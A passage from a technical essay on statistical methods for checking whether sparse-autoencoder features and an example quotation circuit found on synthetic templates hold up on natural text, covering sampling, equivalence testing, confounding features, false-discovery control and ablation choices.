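|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

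Accuracy is the simple matching coefficient between a feature and a label, so it hardly changes when the concept is rare. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it falls if either one falls.

The scores that passed both tests were the Pearson correlation, F1, Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity (which resembles the correlation but doesn't subtract the averages) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy and the Spearman correlation failed both. Precision and recall each failed one. Oikarinen and colleagues swap these two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. AUC and balanced accuracy also each failed one test, and which one depended on whether the label or the neuron counted as the truth. Most of these failures occurred only when the concept was rare, as it is for most SAE features.

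The choice of examples can also make a good metric unreliable. Many researchers calculate the correlation on a mix of top-activating and random examples. With 25 of each, the Pearson correlation failed the test for labels that were too broad. If a label wrongly covers one extra token in a thousand, 25 random tokens will include one of these only about 2 percent of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that this reliance on top examples also contributed to the BERT illusion, in which a neuron's meaning seemed to change from one corpus to another.

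A score that passes these tests may still be unsuitable for comparing corpora. In the base-rate example, F1 is 0.97 when half the tokens are true cases and 0.16 when one in a thousand is, even though the feature responds to each kind of token the same way in both cases. Balanced accuracy, which averages the feature's recall with the share of other tokens where it does not fire, is 0.97 in both, but it failed a sanity check. Researchers can use F1 or the correlation to choose between labels within one corpus. To compare corpora, they can report recall, the false-firing rate and the share of eligible positions separately.

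### Sampling natural text

All these figures depend on knowing which tokens are true cases. People can't label a million tokens, so they label a sample, and how they draw the sample determines what they can estimate.

A random sample can estimate any of the figures without bias, but when the concept is rare, most of the work goes into tokens where it is absent. If one token in a thousand is inside a quotation, a random sample of 500 tokens has a 61 percent chance of containing no quoted tokens.

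Filtering for the trigger keeps only eligible positions, so it gives an efficient estimate of recall. It can't estimate precision or the frequency per token, because it discards the tokens where false firings occur. The filter must also be broader than the synthetic template. Searching The Pile for "said" followed by one short quoted sentence would return passages that closely resemble the synthetic ones. A good result on those passages would show that the circuit works with more natural surroundings and vocabulary, but not whether it handles nested or unclosed quotations.

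Stratified sampling divides the tokens into groups, such as bands of activation strength for a feature's firings, and draws some from each. Each labelled token then gets a weight equal to the number of tokens it represents. Without the weights, equal samples from each band would overstate the precision of a feature like the Arabic one if most of its firings are weak.

The silent tokens are harder to sample. In the natural corpus above, A has a true recall of 90 percent and is silent at 999,000 tokens, 100 of which are inside quotations. If a researcher labels 100 silent tokens at random, there is a 99 percent chance that none is inside a quotation, which gives an estimated recall of 100 percent. If one is, it represents 9,990 tokens, and the estimate falls to 8 percent.

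A cheap guess at the labels can direct the sampling. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tried this on neurons in image models. A second model guessed whether each image contained the concept. They then sampled an image more often if both the guess and the neuron's activation were far from average, and corrected for this with the identity

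average of h(x) over the dataset = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over the sample

where h is the quantity of interest, p(x) is the probability of drawing image x in a uniform sample, and q(x) is the probability they actually used. For the same accuracy, they needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling. Sampling by activation alone was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

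For quotations, the guess could come from counting the quotation marks since the start of the paragraph. Suppose this rule flags 400 of the silent tokens, and 24 of 100 labelled ones are inside quotations. Each labelled token represents 4 flagged tokens, so the estimate is 96 missed cases and a recall of 90 percent, provided the rule misses very few silent tokens inside quotations.

Labelling errors cause more trouble when the concept is rare. The crowdworkers in the study were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If one image in a thousand contains a concept, a single worker would wrongly report it in about 130 of the other 999. Majority voting ignores how rare the concept is, so Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the votes with an initial probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1 percent and three independent workers all report the concept, the probability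 that it is present rises to only about 75 percent. This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

Reweighting can't make up for inputs that are missing altogether, because the formula divides by q(x), which is zero for any input that the sampling can't produce. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this by adding a small constant so that every image had some chance of selection, but templates can't produce text that doesn't fit them. Suppose 60 percent of the quoted tokens in The Pile are in short quotations like those in the templates, and the rest are in long quotations and code strings. Reweighting the synthetic corpus could make its short quotations match those in The Pile in length or vocabulary. If A fires at 98 percent of the tokens in short quotations, its overall rate in The Pile could still be anywhere from 59 percent, if it never fires in the other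 kinds, to 99 percent, if it always does. Narrowing this range requires text that contains those other kinds.

### Estimating recall with generated text

Another way to estimate recall is to write new text that should make a feature fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated this:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature, from 2 million tokens of natural text.
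2. Ask a language model to write 10 similar passages, without giving it a description of the feature.
3. Calculate the share of the new passages in which the feature fires. This is its sensitivity.

Leaving out the description matters because a poor one would produce the wrong kind of text and make the feature falsely appear insensitive.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired in half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 in a fifth or fewer. To check that the passages were suitable, annotators compared them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They judged 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated it.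 Bad writing by the language model therefore explains few of the failures.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature stops a general one from firing, may partly explain this. The average across all features could be different because Tian and colleagues excluded features that had fewer than 15 examples or often stopped firing on shortened passages. These rules removed 79 percent of the features in the largest SAEs.

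When used to check a circuit, the method doesn't test A on kinds of text where A never fires. If A never fires in code strings, its examples won't include any, and neither will the passages modelled on them, so A could score 100 percent while missing every code string. If the 15 examples come from the templates, the test measures only how well A works on more text like the templates.

### When a feature never fires

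Suppose A never fires in a sample of n tokens. Its true frequency may still be above zero. If it fires at a share p of all tokens, and the tokens are independent, the probability of seeing no firings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest frequency that the sample leaves plausible at the 95 percent level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For a million tokens, the bound is 3 per million. Over the 300 billion tokens of The Pile, this would still allow 900,000 firings.

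For a claim about the circuit, n should be the number of eligible positions. A million tokens with only 30 eligible positions can't rule out a firing rate of nearly 10 percent at those positions. The bound also applies to false firings. If A never fired at any of the 8,000 ineligible tokens in the templates, its false-firing rate could still be 3 / 8,000, or 0.04 percent. With 95 percent recall and one eligible position per thousand tokens, its precision in The Pile could then be as low as 72 percent. Even that figure wrongly assumes the tokens outside quotations in The Pile are like those in the templates.

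The bound is too low when firings cluster within documents, as they do for a DNA feature. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If we treat documents, rather than tokens, as independent, the feature could fire in up to 3 in 1,000 of them. If it typically fires 50 times in such a document, its frequency per token could be 0.003 × 0.05, or 150 per million, which is 50 times the bound for independent tokens.

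Taking fewer tokens from each document, and using more documents, reduces this problem. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens for their displays of feature activity, but took only ten from each passage.

### Thresholds and very rare features

Raising the firing threshold usually removes more false firings than true ones, so precision rises and recall falls. The threshold should be the same activation value in both corpora. For scores that need a yes-or-no activation, Oikarinen and colleagues instead counted a neuron as active on a fixed share of inputs, such as the top 5 percent. This is reasonable within one dataset, but doing it separately for each corpus would give the feature the same frequency in both by definition.

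Some features fire on almost every input. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features firing on more than 90 percent of inputs typically make up less than 0.1 percent of an SAE's dictionary, though the share reaches 10 percent in extreme cases. In several common SAE designs, the most active feature usually fires on at least 99 percent of inputs. Such a feature will fire nearly every time A does, whether or not it is related to quotations.

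Features that fire very rarely may be flaws in the SAE. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how many features fired at each frequency, many of their SAEs had two clusters. In one SAE, the clusters were centred on firing rates of about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the features they inspected in the more frequent cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer cluster were. They concluded that the rarer cluster was probably an artifact of training.

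In a comment published with that work, Neel Nanda reported a similar cluster in another one-layer model. More than half of his SAE's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these detected the same direction. A single input activated 95 percent of them. One unusual passage in a natural corpus could therefore change the firing counts of thousands of features.

A rare feature isn't necessarily an artifact, since some concepts are rare, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs have difficulty learning them. Retraining the SAE from different random starting weights gives some evidence about whether a feature is an artifact. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that did not reappear fired on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for those that did. These averages are too close to separate the two groups by frequency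 alone. Including a rare feature in a circuit also requires enough text to observe it firing. Collecting 100 firings takes about 10 million tokens for a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens, and a billion for one that fires once in 10 million.

### Using firing differences to compare datasets

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use differences in firing frequency to identify how datasets differ. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and calculated the share of documents in which each feature fired at more than one token. They then subtracted one dataset's shares from another's and examined the features with the largest differences.

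The top features mostly matched the known differences in tests on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers written in different tones. In a comparison of several chatbots' answers to the same prompts, the features suggested that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than other models did. A language model that read the answers confirmed this, with a difference of 20 percentage points. This check was necessary because a feature's label can be wrong, and absorption can make a feature miss relevant text.

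The same subtraction could show what a set of templates lacks. If features for nested quotations, code strings and unfinished sentences fire on The Pile but never on the templates, the researcher can add those kinds of text. With tens of thousands of features, some will differ in how often they fire by chance, so the researcher should check the largest differences on new documents.

Counting by document prevents one long DNA sequence from dominating the result, but it makes the frequency depend on document length. A feature that fires independently on each token with probability 0.001 in both datasets will fire more than once in about 26 percent of 1,000-token documents, but in only about 0.02 percent of 20-token template sentences. Almost every feature would therefore seem more common in The Pile. Grouping the template sentences into blocks as long as the natural passages removes this difference,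 provided the model still processes each sentence separately.

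## What a small gap between corpora shows

On the templates, feature B fires at 90 percent of the tokens where feature A fires. In the narrow case, where B has almost no other triggers in natural text, the figure for The Pile is 88 percent. The cross-corpus gap, meaning the difference between a statistic's values on the two corpora, is two percentage points. A researcher might conclude that the quotation circuit holds in The Pile, but this conclusion depends on five premises:

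1. The samples are large enough to measure the gap precisely.
2. The statistic would have changed if the circuit had failed.
3. The natural sample includes enough of the kinds of text that matter.
4. A and B detect the same things in both corpora.
5. The association between A and B comes from the mechanism in the proposed circuit.

Any one of them can be false while the gap stays small.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

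Suppose A fires at 2,000 tokens on the templates, and B fires at 1,800 of them, or 90 percent. In a small sample of The Pile, A fires at 20 tokens and B fires at 18 of them, which is also 90 percent. A standard significance test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if the true gap were zero. Here the observed gap is zero, so the test finds no significant difference. But with only 20 firings, the true rate in The Pile could easily be 80 percent.

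*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one. Researchers often overlook the second possibility. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal contained the words "no effect", and that almost all of them concluded this from a non-significant result.

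Equivalence testing is designed for this problem. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would still be too small to matter. If the margin is five points, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true gap is −5 points or lower and one against the hypothesis that it is +5 points or higher. If both tests reject at the 5 percent level, the researcher concludes that the true gap lies within the margin.

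An easier way to reach the same decision is to check whether the 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. For two independent samples, the interval is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ is the conditional firing rate on the templates, p₂ is the rate in the natural corpus, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times A fires. Lakens describes four possible outcomes when a researcher runs both a significance test and an equivalence test. With 1,800 out of 2,000 on the templates, different natural samples could produce all four:

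| B fires, out of A's firings in the natural corpus | Gap (points) | 90% interval (points) | Significantly different? | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0 | −11 to 11 | No | No |
| 880 of 1,000 | −2 | −4.0 to 0.0 | No | Yes |
| 88,000 of 100,000 | −2 | −3.1 to −0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 800 of 1,000 | −10 | −12.4 to −7.6 | Yes | No |

The researcher can establish equivalence from the sample of 1,000 firings, despite its two-point gap, but not from the sample with no gap. With 100,000 firings, the same gap is statistically significant but still too small to matter by the researcher's standard.

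The researcher can calculate the required sample size beforehand, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues included a power analysis in their comparison of common and rare tokens. If the true rate is 90 percent in both corpora, the natural sample needs about 365 independent firings of A for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within the five-point margin. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises this to about 3,200. With fewer than about 100 firings, even identical observed rates of 90 percent would give an interval too wide for the five-point margin.

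These figures assume that firings are independent. If the 1,000 natural firings come from 20 documents, as in the earlier example, the interval for the two-point gap runs from about −13 to +9 points, which is too wide to show equivalence. If further documents varied as much, the researcher would need nearly 300 in total to bring the interval within the margin.

### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues recommend basing the margin on what the theory predicts. In their example, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and a researcher wants to know whether acidity is responsible. Earlier work suggests halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so the researcher sets the margin at 0.1, since a change smaller than 0.1 could not explain the loss of force.

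The same reasoning applies to the quotation circuit. On the templates, B fires at 2.5 percent of the tokens where A does not fire. If the link between A and B failed at some share of A's firings, and B fired at only 2.5 percent of those tokens, the overall rate would fall by that share times 87.5 points. A five-point margin therefore allows the link to fail completely at almost 6 percent of A's firings. If the researcher considers that serious, the margin is too wide.

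When neither theory nor practical consequences suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the study has enough data to detect reliably. This is convenient, but it gives smaller samples wider margins. With 20 natural firings, the margin would be about 20 points, and the sample of 18 out of 20 would pass.

### Would the statistic have changed?

Even a precisely measured gap is uninformative if the statistic would be the same whether or not the circuit worked. Suppose A contributes to B on the templates, but in The Pile a backup feature takes over and A no longer has any effect. If the backup makes B fire on the same tokens, the conditional firing rate doesn't change.

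He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general account of this problem. They consider a true claim about a mechanism and find the most similar mechanism, in terms of the data it would produce, for which the claim would be false. They define D* as the average information that each trial provides to distinguish the two, using the best available mix of experiments. If the chance of wrongly asserting the claim must be at most α, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim needs an average of at least

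log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 0.05 and D* at 0.01, this is about 300. If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough.

Two tiny networks illustrate this. They give the same outputs for the same inputs at a particular delay, but in one the units feed back into one another, while in the other information passes along a chain. No number of trials that record only inputs and outputs at that delay can distinguish them. With a recording from one unit inside the network, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct one. Partial recordings can still be uninformative. In a related network with two hidden units, recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, so even endless recordings can't reveal either reliability separately, but setting one hidden unit to a chosen value can.

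Researchers can check whether the analysis is sensitive enough by running it on a positive control, a case where the link is known to break. For example, they can move B's firings to random tokens in 10 percent of the natural documents. This should reduce the conditional firing rate from 88 to about 79 percent, well outside the margin. If the analysis still shows equivalence, it is too insensitive. However, this control can't show whether the statistic would detect a backup feature, because a backup would leave B's firings where they were.

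Another useful comparison is a network with random weights, which has no learned circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on such a network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. In a similar demonstration with 300 film reviews, some activations in a randomly initialized BERT correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations.

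For the quotation circuit, the researcher would randomize the model's weights, train a new SAE, choose pairs of features by the same rule, and measure their gaps. Even a random network's activations carry information about which tokens are present, so features for full stops and quotation marks could correlate on both corpora just because both follow the same punctuation conventions. If the random model's gaps are as small as the trained model's, the small gaps are not evidence that the trained model learned the circuit.

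### An average can hide a failure

Suppose that 950 of A's 1,000 firings in The Pile are in ordinary prose and 50 are in code strings. B fires at 874 of the prose tokens (92 percent) and 6 of the code tokens (12 percent). The total is still 880, so the equivalence test passes even though the link has almost disappeared in code.

The researcher can avoid this by listing the relevant kinds of text beforehand and testing each separately. But the researcher can claim that the association holds in all of them only if every test passes, which takes much more data. With five kinds of text and an 80 percent chance of passing each test, the chance of passing all five is 33 percent if the tests are independent. If a sample contains no nested quotations, the gap provides no evidence about them, however many documents the sample includes.

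### Features that are no better than random ones

The premise that A and B detect the same things in both corpora is uncertain because false firings and silent tokens can cancel out, as they did in the hedging and absorption example. A more basic doubt is whether the features represent anything the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing SAEs with versions that had random components.

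The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. Yet three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. The true features fired independently, so this experiment doesn't show how well SAEs recover correlated features.

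For real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B, they trained three kinds of baseline:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature has a random direction that never changes.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine when each feature fires, and the SAE learns only the threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can change, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

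The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a classifier used single features to detect concepts, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. On a test of editing facts by changing features, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72. The baselines came close on concept detection because some features in a dictionary of over 70,000 will match a given concept by chance.

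These results are weaker than the name "random baseline" suggests. The soft-frozen decoder performed best on most tests, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows training to determine 36 percent of a direction's squared length. Fully frozen decoders did much worse on some tests. With one common SAE design, they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, while ordinary SAEs scored about 0.73. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

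They did not compare corpora, but their baselines would be useful for this. A researcher could train a frozen-decoder SAE on the same activations, choose pairs of features by the same rule, and measure how well their associations hold in The Pile. If they hold as well as those in the ordinary SAE, a small gap between A and B is weak evidence that the ordinary SAE's features are meaningful.

### A third feature that drives both

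Now suppose the other four premises are true, but A has no effect on B. An earlier feature, C, fires throughout every open quotation. It makes A fire at 95 percent of those tokens and, independently, makes B fire at 90 percent. On the templates, C fires at 2,000 tokens, A fires at 1,900 of these, and B fires at 1,710 of the tokens where A fires. In The Pile, the corresponding numbers are 1,000, 950 and 855. The conditional firing rate is 90 percent in both, so the gap is zero.

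A larger natural sample would only estimate that rate more precisely. A third or fourth corpus wouldn't help much either, because the model's weights determine C's effects on A and B just as they would determine a link from A to B. Either could therefore produce an association that persists across corpora.

If the researcher knows about C, the counts offer some evidence. At tokens where C fires, B should fire equally often with and without A. But in The Pile, C fires without A at only 50 tokens, so B's rate there has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The comparison would be impossible if A were a perfect copy of C, since C would never fire without A, or if the SAE had no feature for C. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well.

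### Pairs chosen because they correlate

Researchers usually choose A and B by searching many pairs and keeping those with the strongest association on the synthetic corpus. Some of these pairs are strongly associated in general, but others scored high by chance on that set of templates. The chosen pairs will therefore tend to have a weaker association in any new sample, even one from the same source.

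Suppose the true phi coefficients of all candidate pairs have an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the limited set of templates adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both follow a normal distribution, then a pair with a measured phi of 0.80 has an expected true phi of

0.20 + (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.62

A researcher who then measured 0.62 on The Pile might blame the new corpus for a drop that would also have occurred on new templates. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* describes how Vul and colleagues criticized a similar practice in brain imaging. Researchers had selected small brain regions for passing a threshold, then used the same data to measure the effect in those regions, which inflated the correlations.

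The simplest remedy is to split the templates in half, keeping each template's sentences together as in resampling, then choose the pairs on one half and measure the synthetic association on the other. Splitting lowers sensitivity. *Predicting IQ change from brain structure* found no significant brain regions in a split-half analysis after correcting for multiple tests, and attributed this to the smaller sample. The researcher can waste less data by leaving out one template at a time, choosing pairs on the rest, and measuring them on the omitted template.

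Matched random pairs show how much association to expect without a circuit. If they match A and B only in firing rates, most will have little association in either corpus, and so only a small gap between the two. A stricter comparison uses pairs that are as strongly associated as A and B on the templates but have no proposed connection. If 80 percent of these pairs also keep their association in The Pile, then the same result for A and B is only weak evidence for the circuit.

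### Controlling false discoveries

Among 10,000 unrelated pairs, a test at the 5 percent level will wrongly find an association in about 500. False-discovery control limits the average proportion of such errors among the pairs a researcher reports. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one method, called knockoffs, to features that might help to predict whether a film review is positive or negative. It worked as follows:

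1. From an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, take the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from reviews.
2. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, or knockoff. The knockoffs should have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals, but no additional information about the review's sentiment.
3. Train a classifier on the originals and knockoffs together. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the original's to get a score, W.
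4. Keep the features with W above a threshold t.

If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff is equally likely to have the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones are at or above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 features, so at most 11 other features can have scored −0.158 or lower. The target false-discovery rate of 10 percent is an average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these 129 features could be false discoveries.

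The guarantee also depends on modeling the distribution of the features well. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but most SAE features are zero at most tokens, so the real error rate could be different. The results come from one layer and one random seed, and the reported 77.4 percent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier. Enkhbayar also concluded that the 75 percent of features not selected carry no relevant information, which again mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence of absence.

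Even so, the method could be useful for circuits. The researcher would use all the candidate features in an earlier layer to predict whether B fires, instead of predicting sentiment. If C were among them and explained the whole association between A and B, A would add no information and would count as a false discovery. The method wouldn't help if C were missing from the candidates. Such methods are still uncommon in this field. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits as work that statisticians could do, and notes that researchers don't agree on how to judge whether an interpretation generalizes.

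### Why a large gap doesn't refute the circuit

A statistic can also change a great deal while the circuit continues to work. Phi fell from 0.875 to 0.199 in the broad case only because B had gained other triggers. The conditional firing rate is less sensitive to this, but false firings of A can lower it. If A has 400 false firings outside quotations, and B correctly stays silent there, the rate falls from 88 percent (880 out of 1,000) to 63 percent (880 out of 1,400), even though the link inside quotations is unaffected.

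Longer quotations would cause a larger gap. A closing mark is fairly likely almost everywhere in the short template quotations, but in a quotation of 200 tokens it might be likely at only 10. If A fires at all 200 and B at those 10, the conditional rate is 5 percent, a drop of 85 points from the templates, even though both features behave as the circuit description predicts. In such text, a small gap would be evidence against the description. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing only tokens where the description predicts that B will fire.

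Statistics with a cut-off can also change abruptly because small changes move values across the cut-off. He et al. defined a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that carry a task's answer with a success rate above a threshold. At a 95 percent threshold, the circuit size in one language model went from two attention heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. A count of feature pairs with phi above 0.5 could be just as unstable. If many pairs are slightly above 0.5 on the templates and slightly below it in The Pile, the count will fall sharply even though no association has changed much.

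### Can observation be enough?

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from activations without intervening on them. Some of the best evidence for observation alone comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Wattenberg and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could succeed in training by checking only that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or by also checking that they were properly nested, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested.

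Some attention heads attended to positions according to their nesting depth, the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. Two- and three-layer models with at least one such head on strings like the training data were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. Li and colleagues could therefore predict behaviour on unfamiliar text from attention patterns on familiar text, without any intervention.

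However, the heads may not have caused that behaviour. The researchers replaced all of a model's attention with equal attention to every earlier token. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with heads that detected negative depth but rose in models with another type of depth-tracking head, though both types were equally associated with the nesting rule. Because the ablation removed all attention patterns at once, it can't show exactly what any one head contributed.

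Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about mechanisms need causal evidence to generalize reliably. They use Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. Observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about the average effect of a change. A counterfactual claim, about what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different, requires further assumptions. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For example, a layer's activations might predict whether a model will refuse a request because an earlier layer causes both the activations and the refusal.

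In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to be stronger than the evidence justified. They caution that this partly reflects the field's loose vocabulary, in which verbs such as "encodes" may or may not imply a cause. They also argue that success on a practical test supports predictions about new situations only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. This is their reply to researchers who think such success is enough.

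These positions are more compatible than they seem. Li and colleagues wanted to predict which rule a model would follow, and they had 270 models on which to check whether an attention pattern was a reliable sign of it. A researcher with one model and one pair of features can't run that check. The claim that A contributes to B is also causal, and something that predicts a behavior may not cause it. One type of depth-tracking head predicted the nesting rule while apparently interfering with it.

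But the same experiments show that causal evidence from one kind of text may not transfer to another. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on strings like the training data by only 0.5 percent on average, yet had large effects on the new strings in many models. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. In some one-layer models, an old shortcut of checking only the first parenthesis had no visible effect on familiar strings but determined the answers on new ones. Ablating A could therefore have an effect on The Pile even if it has none on the templates.

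## Intervening on the circuit in natural text

To test whether feature A contributes to feature B in The Pile, a researcher has to change A there and see whether B changes. On the templates, a second sentence with nearly the same words but no quotation marks supplies an activation to patch in, but passages in The Pile have no such counterpart. Deleting the opening mark from a real passage would leave a stray closing mark, shift every later token, and change every feature that responds to quotation marks, not only A. Changing A's activation directly is cleaner.

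### Ablating a feature where it fires

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural passages and record A's activation, B's activation and the loss at every token.
2. Run it again. Wherever A fires, subtract a × d from the residual stream, where a is A's activation and d is its decoder direction. Leave everything else alone, including the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
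3. Let the later layers respond, and record B's activation and the loss again.
4. Calculate the changes for each document, and resample documents to get a range.

The change in B tests the link from A to B, while the change in the loss tests whether A affects the model's predictions by any route. A could affect B without affecting the loss if other features also raise the logit of the closing mark. Ablating A at a single token may also have little effect, because A fires throughout a quotation and a later attention head can still read it from the neighbouring tokens. The researcher should also try ablating A across the whole quotation.

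The average change in loss can hide a real effect. Suppose A fires at 1,000 tokens, and the closing mark comes next at 40 of them. Ablating A raises the loss by 0.5 at each of those 40. At each of the other 960, it lowers the loss by 0.02, because the model assigns less probability to a closing mark that doesn't come next. The increases add up to 20 and the decreases to 19.2, so the average loss rises by only 0.0008. The average absolute change is 0.039, almost 50 times as large.

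The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem by measuring how far the model's predictions have moved, for better or worse:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, qᵢ is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical, and it is never negative.

Ablating almost any active feature changes something, so the researcher also needs a comparison. One option is to ablate 100 random features from A's layer that fire about as often and as strongly as A. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* made a similar comparison in 2026 with random attention heads. Matching the frequency is not enough to test the link to B, because a random feature that fires at one token in a thousand will mostly fire outside quotations. B is usually inactive there, so ablating the random feature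 can hardly lower it. Features that also fire inside quotations provide a harder and fairer comparison.

### What to put in A's place

Every ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can determine the result. Suppose A has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, and it fires at 20 percent of tokens in the templates, 0.1 percent of tokens in The Pile, and 90 percent of eligible positions in The Pile.

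| Replacement where A fires | Value | Share of A's activation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Average over The Pile | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Average over the templates | 0.2 | 80% |
| Average over eligible positions in The Pile | 0.9 | 10% |

The average over eligible positions preserves the information that a token is inside a quotation. It removes only what distinguishes one such token from another, so a researcher who used this average might conclude that A hardly matters. Zero is a natural replacement value for an SAE feature, because most features are at zero most of the time. It is less natural for a head or an MLP layer, which always adds something to the residual stream.

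Replacing a circuit's activations with those from another prompt can do more damage than replacing the entire model's. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found this for two circuits in GPT-2 small in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, using activations from a prompt with different key words. One was the indirect-object circuit, and the other was the greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. When they used zeros instead, replacing only the circuit's activations did not do more damage.

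A likely reason is that a full replacement makes the model answer the other prompt coherently, while a partial one mixes the two prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it, especially with replacements of this kind.

### Keeping only the circuit

Faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit works with everything else ablated, is harder to test on natural text. Predicting ordinary text requires knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and facts, so a model reduced to the quotation circuit would predict almost every token badly. The overall loss would be high even if the circuit were correct.

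The researcher can instead score only the behaviour that the circuit should explain. Suppose that, at the positions where B should fire, its average activation is 0.88 in the full model, 0.60 with only the circuit, and 0.02 with everything ablated. The faithfulness is then (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.88 − 0.02), or 0.67. The shortfall could mean that the circuit lacks a component between A and B, or that A no longer works properly because the earlier layers, which recognize quotations, are ablated. Keeping all the layers before A intact, and ablating only the other routes to B, would distinguish between these explanations.

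Another approach restricts one component to its proposed role and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the model's predictions barely change, that role accounts for most of what the component contributes. The best example on natural text is a study of copy suppression.

### Why some heads lower the right answer

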